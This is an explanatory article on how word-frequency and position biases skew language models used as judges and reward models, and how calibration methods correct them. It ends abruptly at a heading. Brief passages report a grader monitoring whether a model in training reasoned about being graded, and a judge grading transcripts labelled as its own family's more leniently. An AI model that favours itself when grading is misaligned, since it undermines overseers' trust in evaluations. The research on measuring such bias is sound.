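# Frequency-driven priors in language models used as judges and reward models

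## What is an AI judge, and what is a frequency-driven prior?

An AI judge is a language model prompted to compare, score or classify text, usually another model's output. The practice is also called LLM-as-a-judge, where LLM stands for large language model. Developers use judges to rank chatbots, filter training data, check transcripts for bad behaviour and supply the reward for training new models. *Judging the Judges* (2026), a paper on such rewards, describes LLM-as-a-judge as the dominant evaluation paradigm. Developers use judges largely because they cost far less per comparison than human annotators.

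A judge's verdict should depend on the text being judged, but it can partly come from a prior, which is a leaning the judge has before it weighs the content of the answers. For example, a judge may lean towards the letter A, the score 4, or an answer that mentions a famous name. A frequency-driven prior is one that depends on how often a word, name or phrasing occurs in the model's training text.

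### How a language model arrives at a verdict

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given all the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. It learns these probabilities in pretraining, when the developer runs a huge amount of text through the model and keeps adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, to raise the probability of the tokens that really came next. A common word is often the right guess, so training raises its probability, most of all where the context gives little help.

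Pretraining produces a base model, and developers build everything else from it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, describes the usual sequence. Developers first pretrain the model on public web text, other datasets and synthetic data from other models, then post-train it to turn the text predictor into an assistant.

A judge produces its verdict by the same next-token prediction. Suppose the prompt ends with "The better answer is", and the model assigns a probability of 0.48 to the token A and 0.32 to the token B, with the remaining 0.20 spread over other tokens. A and B are the verdict tokens. Their log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, are ln(0.48/0.32), or about 0.41. Zero would mean a tie, and a negative number would mean a win for B. Many prompts ask the judge to write out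 its reasoning first. That reasoning becomes context for the verdict token and may largely determine it, though a leaning can enter the reasoning too.

### Three kinds of judge

A pairwise judge sees a question and two answers and picks the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie. A scoring judge sees a single answer and gives it a number. In one sample prompt from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the judge has to reason step by step and then give a rating from 1 to 10 on helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. Scoring prompts often include a rubric, which lists the criteria or explains what each score means. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested judges for twelve biases and used pairs for most of them, reasoning that context easily sways a score when the judge has no reference answer.

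A reward model takes a question and an answer and outputs one number, the reward, instead of a verdict token. *JudgeStealer* (2026) notes that a prompted judge gets its criteria from the prompt, so the same judge can serve many tasks, while a reward model gets its criteria from its training data and usually offers no explanation. That data consists of preferences, which are pairs of answers with the better one marked.

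The standard method for training a reward model, Bradley–Terry training, assumes that answer a is preferred to answer b with probability σ(r(a) − r(b)), where r is the model's reward for an answer and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. For each pair in the data, training adjusts the weights to raise the preferred answer's reward relative to the other's.

Current systems mix these kinds of judge. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on an open model from the Chinese laboratory StepFun, describes a "generative" reward model for tasks without a checkable answer. This reasoning model compares each response with a fixed reference and outputs its confidence that the response wins. StepFun converts the confidence into a Bradley–Terry win rate and uses that as the reward. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes training a model to predict how an environment will respond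 to an agent's actions. A judge rates each prediction from 1 to 5 on five dimensions, and the reward is the mean times five. An extra point on one dimension therefore adds one point of reward, even if the judge gave it only because it tends to choose 4 over 3. Rule-based checks supply a smaller part of the signal, in a ratio of one to nine.

Anthropic documents its use of models as graders for monitoring and evaluation. During reinforcement learning (training by reward), an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, read transcripts and answered yes or no on whether the model in training had reasoned about being graded. Before release, a judge model scored the new model's behaviour on several dozen dimensions across about 4,100 simulated sessions. Anthropic treats those scores as useful mainly for comparing models. This is a sensible precaution against priors, because a constant bias in the judge cancels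 out when two models' scores are compared, but it doesn't remove a bias towards one model's writing style.

### Evidence plus prior

For a pairwise judge, the log-odds of a verdict split into two parts:

log [P(A) / P(B)] = evidence + prior

The evidence is the part of the judge's preference that depends on how well the two answers meet the criteria. The prior is the preference that remains when both answers meet the criteria equally well. The table covers a judge with a prior of +0.8 towards A and shows the probability it assigns to A as a share of the total for A and B. This judge always reports the likelier token.

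| Evidence for A | P(A) without the prior | P(A) with the prior | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 69% | a tie turns into A |
| −0.3 | 43% | 62% | B turns into A |
| −4 | 1.8% | 3.9% | B either way |
| +4 | 98.2% | 99.2% | A either way |

This prior changes the verdict only when the evidence lies between −0.8 and 0, so a biased judge will look sound on a test set full of easy pairs. Training tends to supply harder pairs. In its work on human preferences, StepFun drew eight responses to each prompt from the model being trained, and responses from one model to the same prompt are often close in quality. When the reward is a win probability instead of a verdict, the prior distorts every reward, by 19 percentage points at a tie in this example and by one or two points at the extremes.

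Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, give the split a more detailed form. In their model, the log-odds that a judge picks the first-shown answer a over answer b are

θ_a − θ_b + c(x_a − x_b) + κ

Here θ is the quality of an answer, x is some feature of its presentation, such as elaboration, and c is how much one unit of that feature adds to the log-odds. The constant κ is a preference for whichever answer comes first. The difference in θ is the evidence, and the other terms make up the prior. Their fits to fifteen real judges show that priors can be large. For DeepSeek-chat, κ was −2.40, so it would choose the first of two equally good and equally elaborate answers only about 8% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, κ was +1.42, so it would choose the first about 81% of the time.

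The sum describes the judge's behaviour, but the network may not compute it by adding two quantities. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) applies a similar additive split to verdicts on a five-step scale from "A much better" to "B much better", and cautions that the split can distort results near the ends of the scale, where the verdict cannot move any further.

A prior can be justified. If only one transcript in a hundred contains the behaviour that a yes-or-no grader looks for, the grader is right to lean towards No unless the transcript contains evidence to the contrary. In a pairwise comparison with random order, favouring A is unjustified because A is the better answer only half the time. A frequency-driven prior is suspect because how often a word appeared in web text is a poor guide to how often it is the right verdict on the task.

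### Where a prior can enter

Token frequency can affect a judgment most directly through the verdict token. If A is generally a more likely token than B, or 4 more likely than 3, some of that difference may carry over into the judgment. A calibration correction estimates this bias, for example from the judge's output on an empty input, and removes it from the probabilities.

A frequency-driven prior can also act on names in the material, since the judge may read that a certain model, company or author produced an answer. Ye and colleagues test this by attaching well-known model names to answers that otherwise carry anonymous labels. The wording of an answer can matter too. If two answers make the same points, one in stock phrases and the other in rare ones, the stock phrases will be more predictable to the judge.

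A reward model does not output a verdict token, but it can still inherit a frequency-driven prior because developers train it from an existing language model. StepFun, for instance, started its generative reward model from its own fine-tuned language model. Whatever the base model learned about common and rare words is present when preference training begins, and that training may not remove it.

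### Three things that look like frequency

Suppose a judge picks A in 60% of comparisons between equally good answers. The cause may be the letter A or the position, since A is usually the first answer. The standard remedy is to run each comparison twice, swapping the answers the second time. *The Format is the Filter* explains that a preference for an answer follows that answer when it moves, while a preference for a position stays with the position. The swap separates the effects of letter and position from the effect of quality, but not from each other, because the first answer is labeled A in both runs. A tester must also vary the labels to separate those two effects, so that the first answer is sometimes labeled B.

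Scores need the same treatment because choosing a score from a rubric is a multiple-choice question, in which 1 is normally at the top of the list and 5 at the bottom. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*. They rotated the list through ten orders, five forwards and five backwards, so that each score appeared in each place twice. A judge with no position bias would then choose each place 20% of the time, even if it preferred the number 4. *OSCAR* (2026) shows that ignoring position bias also makes a judge seem less sensitive to quality than it is.

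A preference for the letter A that remains after position is ruled out shows only a label bias. It could come from A being a top grade in school. To tie the preference to frequency, a tester has to show across many labels that it increases with how common the label is.

Meaning also makes it hard to isolate the effect of frequency for words and names. Ye and colleagues rewrote answers in a different emotional tone while trying to keep their correctness unchanged. Their example of a rewritten answer opens with "Regrettably", and a judge that marks it down may be reacting to the gloomy tone rather than to a rare word. A fair test of frequency would compare words that mean nearly the same but differ in how common they are, such as "use" and "utilise". Names are harder to test because a famous name has a reputation as well as appearing often. Anthropic had Claude Mythos 5.1 grade the same transcripts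 of unacceptable behaviour twice, once labelled as Claude's and once as another frontier model's. It was more lenient towards "Claude" by 0.1 points out of 10. Quality cannot explain the gap, since the transcripts were identical. The cause could be self-preference, reputation or familiarity with the name, but Anthropic presents the test as one of self-preference only.

Real quality is the hardest of the three to rule out, because common wording is often clear, and a judge that rewards it may be right. Xu, Zeng and colleagues prove that comparisons alone, however many, can't distinguish a judge that detects quality from one that rewards a feature x. In their formula, raising every θ by δx and lowering c by δ leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged. They work with length and elaboration, but the algebra holds for any fixed feature of an answer, including how common its words are.

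The ambiguity matters in practice because correcting for length can help or hurt. Length was a misleading signal on the adversarial subsets of LLMBar, a benchmark in which many of the worse answers were designed to look attractive. On one subset, a correction for length and format, fitted using human labels, raised GPT-4o-mini's agreement with those labels from 58% to 86%. On SummEval, a set of machine summaries with human ratings, longer summaries tended to be better. After a length correction that used no human labels, the method recovered 43% of the best summaries, down from 52%.

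They solve this by writing the same content twice, once tersely and once with elaboration. The two versions are then equal in quality by construction, so the θ terms cancel and any remaining preference comes from the presentation or the position. In the largest of these experiments, with 40 pieces of content, this pairing raised the verdicts' information about c from exactly zero to 172.7 nats, a unit of log-likelihood. Without the pairing, it stayed at zero even after a 26-fold increase in comparisons.

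The equivalent test for frequency would present the same content in common and rare wording, balancing the order and keeping the meaning as close as the language allows. It would also need a count of how often each wording appeared in the training data. Anthropic calls its training mix proprietary, so outside researchers who study its models have to estimate frequency from public text or from a model's own probabilities.

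## Why do common words get too much probability, and how is that corrected?

A model learns how common each word is because this makes it better at predicting text. Imagine a model that ignores the context and gives each token w the same probability q(w) every time. If w makes up a share p(w) of the training text, the model's average loss, the error score that training reduces, is

−Σ p(w) log q(w)

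This is smallest when q(w) equals p(w) for every token. The best guess without any context is therefore the list of token frequencies, called the unigram distribution.

Models learn to predict words by their overall frequency very early in training. Meister, Stokowiec and colleagues (2022), in *A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models*, report that after a few hundred training updates a model has probably learnt little grammar or meaning, but it already outputs the unigram distribution of its training text. In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021), models first approached the unigram distribution, then moved away from it while continuing to approach the bigram distribution, in which a word's probability depends on the word before it. Models seem to learn word frequencies first and then adjust them for context.

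*LLM Biases* (2026) offers a theoretical reason why common tokens might keep an early advantage over rare ones. In its mathematical model of training, a language model initially learns each token at a speed proportional to the token's frequency. Developers typically decide when to stop training by watching the average loss. Rare tokens contribute little to that average, so training may end before the model has learned them as well as common ones.

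For predicting text, a leaning towards common words is mostly correct. It becomes a problem when the model has to choose a verdict.

### Where the network stores word frequency

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. The prediction head then turns the final representation into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and converts the logits into probabilities.

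Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, traced part of the frequency effect to a fixed vector that the model's prediction head adds to every representation. The vector makes common words more probable and rare words less so. When they removed it from GPT-2 small, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's average predictions and the word frequencies in its training text rose from 0.14 to 0.83, where zero means the two match exactly. All four sizes of GPT-2 started at 0.14, but the divergence rose only to 0.17 in the two largest, so those models must store most of their information about word frequency elsewhere.

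In the same experiments, Kobayashi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small on abstracts of machine learning papers, and the model picked up new word frequencies while keeping most of the old ones. The correlation between the vector's effect on a word and the word's frequency in the abstracts rose from 0.38 to 0.62, but the correlation with frequency in the original training text fell only from 0.78 to 0.73. If post-training works similarly, a judge will keep much of what its base model learnt about word frequency.

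Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found "token frequency neurons" in the last layer of Pythia 410M, a small model whose training text is public, so they could count the tokens. These neurons shift each token's logit in proportion to the log of its frequency. The less certain the model was, the closer its output tended to be to the unigram distribution. To test a neuron, the researchers fixed its activity at its average value and measured how much the loss changed. For token frequency neurons, the change was substantially smaller when the researchers also held the frequency component of the logits constant.

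Even a small shift of this kind can affect a judge's verdict. Suppose a neuron adds 0.1 × ln p(w) to every logit, and one verdict token is 100 times as common as the other. The log-odds then move by 0.1 × ln 100, or 0.46, which turns a tie into 61% to 39% in favor of the more common token.

One of the neurons unexpectedly brought the output closer to the unigram distribution by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones. Stolfo and colleagues infer that this model, at least, gives common tokens more probability on average than their frequency in ordinary text justifies.

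Later work also finds effects of word frequency inside the network. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) describes a unigram prior that models both encode and temper. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) used a trained probe to read out a model's predictions at each layer, and found that common tokens dominate the top guesses in early layers. The probe could have caused this, since it also learns from text full of common words. The researchers therefore trained another probe with a thousandth as many updates on the most frequent token, and that token still dominated. These experiments all concern next-word prediction in general, so the effect on judges' verdicts needs separate evidence.

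### How frequency reaches the verdict

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) linked word frequency to errors in classification, which is close to what a judge does. They prompted GPT-2 and three sizes of GPT-3 with up to eight solved examples and then a new input, and measured the probability of each possible label. The tasks included six kinds of text classification, as well as recalling facts and extracting details, such as a film's director, from a sentence. Accuracy depended heavily on the prompt. Reordering the same four examples changed the smallest GPT-3's accuracy on movie reviews from 54.3% to 93.4%.

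They attributed this instability to three biases. Majority label bias favours answers that are frequent among the examples. In the fact-recall task with four examples, 50.2% of the smallest GPT-3's answers repeated one of the example answers, when only 24.7% should have. Recency bias favours the answers nearest the end of the prompt. After three positive reviews and then one negative one, the model called nearly 90% of new reviews negative. Both biases come from the prompt, not from frequency in training text, and can affect a judge whose prompt contains graded examples.

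The third, common token bias, is a frequency-driven prior. In DBPedia, a set of texts divided equally among 14 topics, GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". The correlation between a topic name's frequency and how often GPT-3 predicted it was 0.67, but with only 14 names the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 0.2 to 0.9. Zhao and colleagues also had to take the frequencies from Google Ngrams instead of GPT-3's training text, and the names differ in meaning too. The result supports a frequency effect but doesn't establish its size.

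Together, the three biases often simply shifted the model's probabilities. With one movie-review prompt, GPT-3 gave a high probability of Positive to many negative reviews, so the usual cut-off of 0.50 produced many false positives. Raising the cut-off to 0.68 brought accuracy to 94%, because the model had mostly ranked the reviews correctly. This is why a simple correction, such as subtracting a constant, can work so well.

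### When synonyms split the probability

A correct answer can also lose because people have several ways of saying it. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a question about what someone should use to submerge himself in water, with the options a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A language model spreads its probability over every possible string, so "bathtub", which isn't an option, takes probability away from the correct answer, "whirlpool bath". GPT-3 picks "USA" over "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but if the option reads "U.S. of A.", it picks Canada.

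This problem overlaps with word frequency, since it affects the rarer synonym most, but it has a different cause. A phrase may be rare because few people write about the thing it describes, or because they usually call that thing something else.

To isolate the effect of competition between synonyms, Holtzman and colleagues reversed the questions in COPA, a test of cause and effect. In one example, the model has to complete "The bar closed because" with either "it was crowded" or "it was 3 AM", and GPT-3 gave "it was crowded" the higher probability. In the reversed version, the model scores "the bar closed" after each explanation. Because it scores the same words both times, different wordings of the answer don't compete for probability, and "the bar closed" gets a higher probability after "it was 3 AM". Changing "3 AM" to "3:30AM" cut the answer's probability by a factor of about 55 in the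 original version but barely changed the probability of "the bar closed" in the reversed one.

They conclude that competition is the main reason raw probabilities do badly, but their full results support this less clearly than the example does. If competition were the main problem, reversing the questions should have raised accuracy. Accuracy rose for only four of the eight model sizes, stayed the same for one and fell for the other three, including the largest GPT-3, which went from 85.2% to 83.6%. With their correction for common phrases, described below, that model reached 89.2% on the original questions, so the correction may be removing more than competition between synonyms.

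A judge restricted to Yes and No has less of this problem, though "Yes" with and without a leading space can be two different tokens. *RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) adds the probabilities of the two versions before comparing verdicts.

### Four corrections and their assumptions

The best-known general corrections all estimate how likely each verdict is before the content comes in, and then divide by it:

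corrected P(y | x) ∝ P(y | x) / prior(y)

Here y is a verdict and x is the text the judge assesses. The instructions and any examples stay the same throughout. The sign ∝ means the results still need rescaling to add up to 1. In log-odds, the division subtracts the prior from the sum of evidence and prior. The corrections differ mainly in how they estimate the prior.

**Contextual calibration**, from Zhao and colleagues, puts an empty input such as "N/A" where the text would go:

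prior(y) = P(y | "N/A")

The method estimates the prior by averaging the judge's verdict probabilities over "N/A", "[MASK]" and an empty string. It assumes that a judge with nothing to assess should give every verdict equal probability, and that any bias it shows there applies unchanged to real texts. It needs no labelled data and works for any set of verdict tokens. On the tasks tested, it raised accuracy by as much as 30 percentage points. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) still uses it, with a separate "N/A" measurement for each order of the labels and a minimum of 10⁻¹⁰ for the estimated prior, so that a near-zero prior can't make the corrected score extremely large.

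**Domain-conditional pointwise mutual information** suits answers that are whole phrases. Holtzman and colleagues keep only a stub of the prompt, such as the word "because" in the example of the bar, and measure how likely each answer is after it:

PMI(x, y) = log [P(y | x) / P(y | stub)]

The score measures how much the question raises the answer's probability above its usual level. The assumption is that an answer's probability after the stub reflects its wording rather than its truth. With the largest GPT-3, this scoring was best or tied for best on 10 of 16 test sets. Accuracy rose from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, but fell from 73.5% to 63.3% on the easy questions in ARC, another science test. Holtzman and colleagues suspect that many correct answers to those easy questions are stock phrases, so a bias towards familiar phrases had been helping.

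Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, observed that the topic of a task can create a leaning of its own. Medical notes, for example, mostly concern people who are ill, so typical medical vocabulary may push a model towards "sick" over "healthy" whatever the notes describe. Their **domain-context calibration** draws random words from the texts to be judged, makes M nonsense texts of average length from them, and averages the results:

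prior(y) = (1/M) Σ P(y | random text j)

They use M = 20, and assume that the scrambled words keep the vocabulary's influence but lose the evidence. In their main example, the task was to sort tweets into "hate" and "neutral". GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, favored neither label when given random English words, but gave "hate" a probability of 0.95 when given random words from the tweets. This is a prior in the sense used here, but it comes from associations between words, not from the frequency of the word "hate".

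**Batch calibration** uses no artificial input at all. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, average the judge's own outputs over a batch of N real texts and subtract the average:

corrected score(y, x) = log P(y | x) − (1/N) Σ log P(y | x_j)

This adds almost no computation, since the judge has to assess the texts anyway and about ten unlabelled texts were enough for good results. The method assumes that the evidence for the different verdicts cancels out across the batch, so it treats any imbalance in the average as bias.

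### A worked example

Suppose a judge has to say whether an answer is correct, and gives Yes 0.70 and No 0.30. On an empty input it gives Yes 0.80 and No 0.20. Contextual calibration divides each probability by its prior:

- Yes: 0.70 / 0.80 = 0.875
- No: 0.30 / 0.20 = 1.5

The two results add up to 2.375. Dividing each by that total gives Yes about 0.37 and No about 0.63, so the verdict changes from Yes to No. In log-odds, the judge's output is ln(0.70/0.30) = 0.85 in favour of Yes, the prior is ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39, and the evidence is the difference, −0.54. The evidence is negative because the judge gives Yes a lower probability with the answer (0.70) than without it (0.80). After this correction, an answer needs a raw Yes probability above 0.80 to pass.

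The flip corrects an error if the prior was 0.80 because "Yes" is a common word. But if the prior was 0.80 because 80% of the answers this judge grades are correct, then 0.70 was the right probability. In that case, the correction discards the base rate and gives the probability that would be right if half the answers were correct.

### Where the corrections fail

The empty input used for calibration can introduce its own bias. Fei and colleagues found that calibrating GPT-J with "N/A" on reviews tilted its verdicts towards Positive, while calibrating with random English words did not. The choice of input also affected scores in Zhao and colleagues' tests. On movie reviews, GPT-3 scored 66.5% without calibration, 69.1% with "the" as the empty input, and 79.4% with "the man." On news topics, it scored 62.0% with "the man." and 64.5% with "N/A".

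A placeholder such as "N/A" can itself count as evidence for an answer. In some tasks the model reads two texts and says whether the first supports the second. If both are "N/A", they are identical, and a model may reasonably answer that one supports the other. Zhou and colleagues think this explains a failure they saw on QNLI, where the model decides whether a sentence answers a question. Contextual calibration cut the accuracy of PaLM 2-S, a Google model, from 81.2% to 56.9%. Domain-context calibration cut it to 65.6%, perhaps because the model found accidental relations between the random words. Batch calibration, which uses real pairs of texts, gave 82.5%. Calibrating a pairwise judge with empty answers has the same problem. Two empty answers look like a tie or like two equally bad answers, so the judge's response to them tells us little about its leaning when both answers are good.

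Averaged over 13 language tasks, batch calibration raised PaLM 2-S's accuracy from 66.2% to 74.4%, while contextual calibration lowered it to 62.4%. But batch calibration lowered the larger PaLM 2-L's accuracy by about three percentage points on two tests of whether sentences or questions mean the same thing. Zhou and colleagues also tried multiplying the correction by an adjustable strength, which they set using labelled data. On one of those two tests, this raised PaLM 2-S's accuracy from 68.6% to 74.3%, so the full average was the wrong amount to subtract there.

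Batch calibration's assumption fails when most answers are good, and the correction can then bias an unbiased judge. For example, suppose an unbiased judge gives correct answers a Yes probability of 0.90 and wrong ones 0.10, or +2.20 and −2.20 in log-odds. If 80% of the answers are correct, the batch average is 0.8 × 2.20 − 0.2 × 2.20, or about 1.32. Batch calibration treats this average as bias and subtracts it. A correct but slightly unclear answer with a Yes probability of 0.75, or +1.10, then falls to −0.22, which flips the verdict to No.

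Batch calibration assumes that each verdict is correct equally often. This holds by design in pairwise comparisons with random order, but not for a yes-or-no grader that looks for rare misbehaviour, where the correction will push many innocent transcripts towards Yes. A calibration set with known labels is safer for such a grader. Bhatt and Ivanova's method, RBCorr, subtracts average log-probabilities, as batch calibration does, but measures them on about 100 labelled questions in which every correct verdict is equally common. The texts the judge assesses later can then have any mix of verdicts.

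None of these corrections identifies the cause of the prior it removes. The verdict probabilities on an empty input reflect the frequency of the verdict tokens, but also the instructions, the examples and the layout. A gain in accuracy after calibration shows that the judge was biased, but not that word frequency caused the bias.

### Tests on newer models

The results so far come from models that developers no longer use as judges, and most of those were base models. Instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, seems to leave less for these methods to correct. An early sign came from Fei and colleagues, who tested an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 on three sets of tweets. When the prompt included task instructions, contextual calibration lowered its score from 64.1 to 56.7, while domain-context calibration raised it to 68.1. (The score is macro-F1,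 which weights all classes equally.)

In 2026, Bhatt and Ivanova measured the difference more directly by testing twelve open models in matched pairs of base and instruction-tuned versions. The tuned models and the larger models usually spread their verdicts more evenly. They also compared the corrections on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. The table shows how much each correction changed accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over six sets of two-way and three-way questions and four sets of four-choice exam questions.

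| Correction | Two- and three-way, base | Two- and three-way, tuned | Four-choice, base | Four-choice, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual calibration | +9.6 | +2.0 | −11.0 | −0.9 |
| Batch calibration | +11.0 | +2.1 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| RBCorr | +11.9 | +2.8 | −0.3 | −0.1 |

Instruction tuning shrank the gains by three quarters or more. The models started with little bias on the four-choice questions, and contextual calibration introduced some. The base model's answers became far more lopsided, presumably because its bias when given "N/A" differed from its bias on real questions. The correct verdicts in these test sets were also equally common, which is the best case for batch calibration.

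Corrections rarely transfer between settings. In the transfer tests, a correction measured in one setting and applied in another counted as a success if it kept at least 80% of both the accuracy gain and the reduction in bias. Only 10% of transfers between prompts succeeded, 10% between models and 22% between datasets. If the prior came only from how common the verdict tokens were in training, a correction measured with one prompt should work for the same model with another. Frequency therefore explains only part of the prior, and a developer who changes the judge's prompt has to measure the prior again.

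The prior can even change from one input to the next. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) considers prompts whose solved examples differ for each input, which makes the majority and recency effects vary too. A single fixed correction can miss this variation, but estimating a new prior for every input can take too much computation.

Verdicts longer than one token also need a correction for length. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that existing corrections typically assume one-token labels, and that models also favour some labels because of their length. A phrase's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so extra tokens tend to lower it. The paper's method adjusts each label's probability for its length before calibrating, which is useful for a judge that gives verdicts such as "partly correct" or "A much better".

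*Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) tests that method, along with contextual calibration and batch calibration, on diffusion language models, which fill in masked words over several steps instead of writing from left to right. It counts a biased case as repaired if 20% to 80% of the verdicts end up positive, a lenient standard that a badly skewed judge could still meet. The paper treats batch calibration as a way to locate the bias, not as a fix ready for use.

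Reasoning models are harder to correct because they write out an argument before the verdict. If the reasoning concludes that the answer is right, the judge might then give Yes a probability of 0.999, and dividing by the same priors of 0.80 and 0.20 lowers this only to 0.996. Correcting the last token doesn't remove a bias that already shaped the reasoning. A tester could instead measure the bias by running the judge many times on a neutral input and counting the verdicts, but would first need an input that the model doesn't dismiss as missing.

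It is unclear whether reasoning alone removes priors, and the recent studies mostly measure other biases. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that judges with thinking mode on were more consistent under every bias it tested. For example, consistency rose from 73.9% to 83.5% when the bias was towards longer answers. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested a set of cognitive biases, comparing reasoning models with matched non-reasoning ones in four model families, with thinking limits of up to 8,192 tokens. The reasoning model was not less biased in any family, and longer thinking did not reliably reduce the bias.

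Reasoning can also reinforce an early leaning. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) asked a model for an immediate answer and then for a fully reasoned one, and found that the reasoning often ended at the same wrong answer. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), prompting four small models to explain their choices first made their position bias stronger, and in one case reversed it. For Llama 3.1 8B, the estimated bias rose from 0.17 to 2.63. The results from these small models may not apply to the strongest reasoning judges, but they show that reasoning before a verdict doesn't guarantee that the verdict is free of the judge's prior.

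## Does it matter whether the options are called A and B?

Researchers have not settled whether judges that pick A too often mainly favour the letter itself or the option's position. The distinction matters because only a preference for the letter could come from how often it appears in training text.

### Separating the letter from the place

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, separated the two using multiple-choice exams, which resemble a pairwise comparison with more options. They tested 20 models on three sets of questions. To show the size of the problem, they moved every correct answer to the same position. Llama-30B scored 68.2% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, when all the correct answers were at A, and 41.2% when they were at D. GPT-3.5-turbo scored highest with them at C (74.2%) and lowest with them at D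 (60.9%).

Their measure of bias is the standard deviation of the model's recall across the answer letters. Recall for a letter is the share of questions the model gets right among those where that letter is the correct answer. An unbiased model has about the same recall for every letter, so the standard deviation is close to zero. For GPT-3.5-turbo on MMLU, it was 5.5 percentage points.

They then ran two experiments. In one, they shuffled the letters, so that a list might run B, D, A, C. The spread of recalls barely changed, at 5.1 points. In the other, they removed the letters and had the model write out its chosen option, and the spread fell to 1.0. They concluded that the preference for letters, which they call token bias, is the main cause, and that the preference for places is smaller and less regular. Across all 20 models, removing the letters cut the spread on MMLU by an average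 of 6.4 points. For Llama-2-13B, however, the spread rose from 7.5 to 9.6, perhaps because its preferences for letters and places had partly cancelled each other out.

The shuffling experiment is the better evidence. Removing the letters also changes the task, because the model has to produce a whole answer instead of one token, which could explain some of the drop. Shuffling keeps the task the same, although the odd layout lowered GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy from 67.2% to 63.9%.

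Removing the letters is not a practical fix either, because it lowered average accuracy on all three sets, by up to 7.0 points. Telling GPT-3.5-turbo that the options were in random order and that it should consider them without bias still left a spread of 6.1 points.

### What a swap can and cannot measure

Judges that output probabilities allow a more exact calculation. Suppose a judge compares answers x and y, and its log-odds for x are 1.2 when x comes first and −0.4 when x comes second. Let m be the merit of x, meaning the judge's preference for it on content alone, and let b be the bonus an answer gets for being first and being called A. Then

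m + b = 1.2

m − b = −0.4

Adding the equations gives m = 0.4, and subtracting them gives b = 0.8. The judge gives x a probability of 77% in one order and 40% in the other. Without the bias, it would give x 60% in both.

The bonus b is the sum of a slot bias s and a letter bias l, and ordinary swaps cannot separate the two, however many are run. A judge with s = 0.8 and l = 0 produces the same numbers as one with s = 0 and l = 0.8, or one with s = 2 and l = −1.2. The constant κ that Xu and colleagues fitted to fifteen judges has the same ambiguity if the first answer always carried the same label.

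Testing both orders of the options with both assignments of letters separates slot bias from letter bias. The table continues the example with a slot bias of 0.5 and a letter bias of 0.3.

| Where x appears | What x is called | Log-odds for x | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | m + s + l | 1.2 |
| Second | B | m − s − l | −0.4 |
| First | B | m + s − l | 0.6 |
| Second | A | m − s + l | 0.2 |

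If x stays in first place but its name changes from A to B, its log-odds fall by 2l, here 0.6. If x keeps the name A but moves from first place to second, they fall by 2s, here 1.0. Three of the four arrangements are enough to solve for m, s and l, so the fourth can test whether the biases are additive. If they are, the log-odds of x in the two arrangements where the first answer is called A sum to 2m, and so do those in the two where it is called B. Here both sums are 0.8. Different sums would mean that the biases interact, which is plausible because a list starting with B is unusual.

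### How PriDe estimates the prior

PriDe, short for "debiasing with prior estimation", is the correction that Zheng, Zhou and colleagues built on this kind of arithmetic. It works for any number of options and assumes that

P(letter) ∝ prior(letter) × P(the option with that letter)

The method has five steps:

1. Take a small sample of the questions, such as 5%.
2. Ask each sampled question n times, where n is the number of options, rotating the options so that each one carries every letter once.
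3. Average the log-probability of each letter over the n runs. Every option contributes equally to every letter's average, so any difference between the letters comes from the prior.
4. Turn the averages into probabilities that sum to 1, and average these over the sampled questions.
5. Ask each remaining question once, divide each letter's probability by its prior, and pick the letter with the highest result.

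With two options, this is the swap from the example. The judge's log-odds for A are 1.2 when A stands for x and 0.4 when A stands for y. They average 0.8, so PriDe estimates the prior for A at 69%. PriDe doesn't need correct answers or an artificial input such as "N/A", but it removes letter and slot bias together, so it doesn't show how much of each there was.

PriDe's main advantage is that it needs little extra computation, only 15% more with four options and a 5% sample. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, it reduced the spread of recalls by 5.6 points and raised accuracy by 1.3 points, averaged over the 20 models. Rotating every question takes four times as much computation as asking it once, and it reduced the spread by 8.6 points and raised accuracy by 5.7. PriDe achieved about two thirds of that reduction in bias but less than a quarter of the gain in accuracy. The rest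 of the accuracy gain probably comes from averaging over several orders, which works a little like asking several models.

Full rotation can also correct for an extreme bias. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), small models chose the first letter about 95% of the time regardless of the options' content, even with worked examples or step-by-step reasoning. The researchers added up each option's log-probability over four rotations, which cancels the bias if it is the same in every rotation.

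### How often a swap changes the winner

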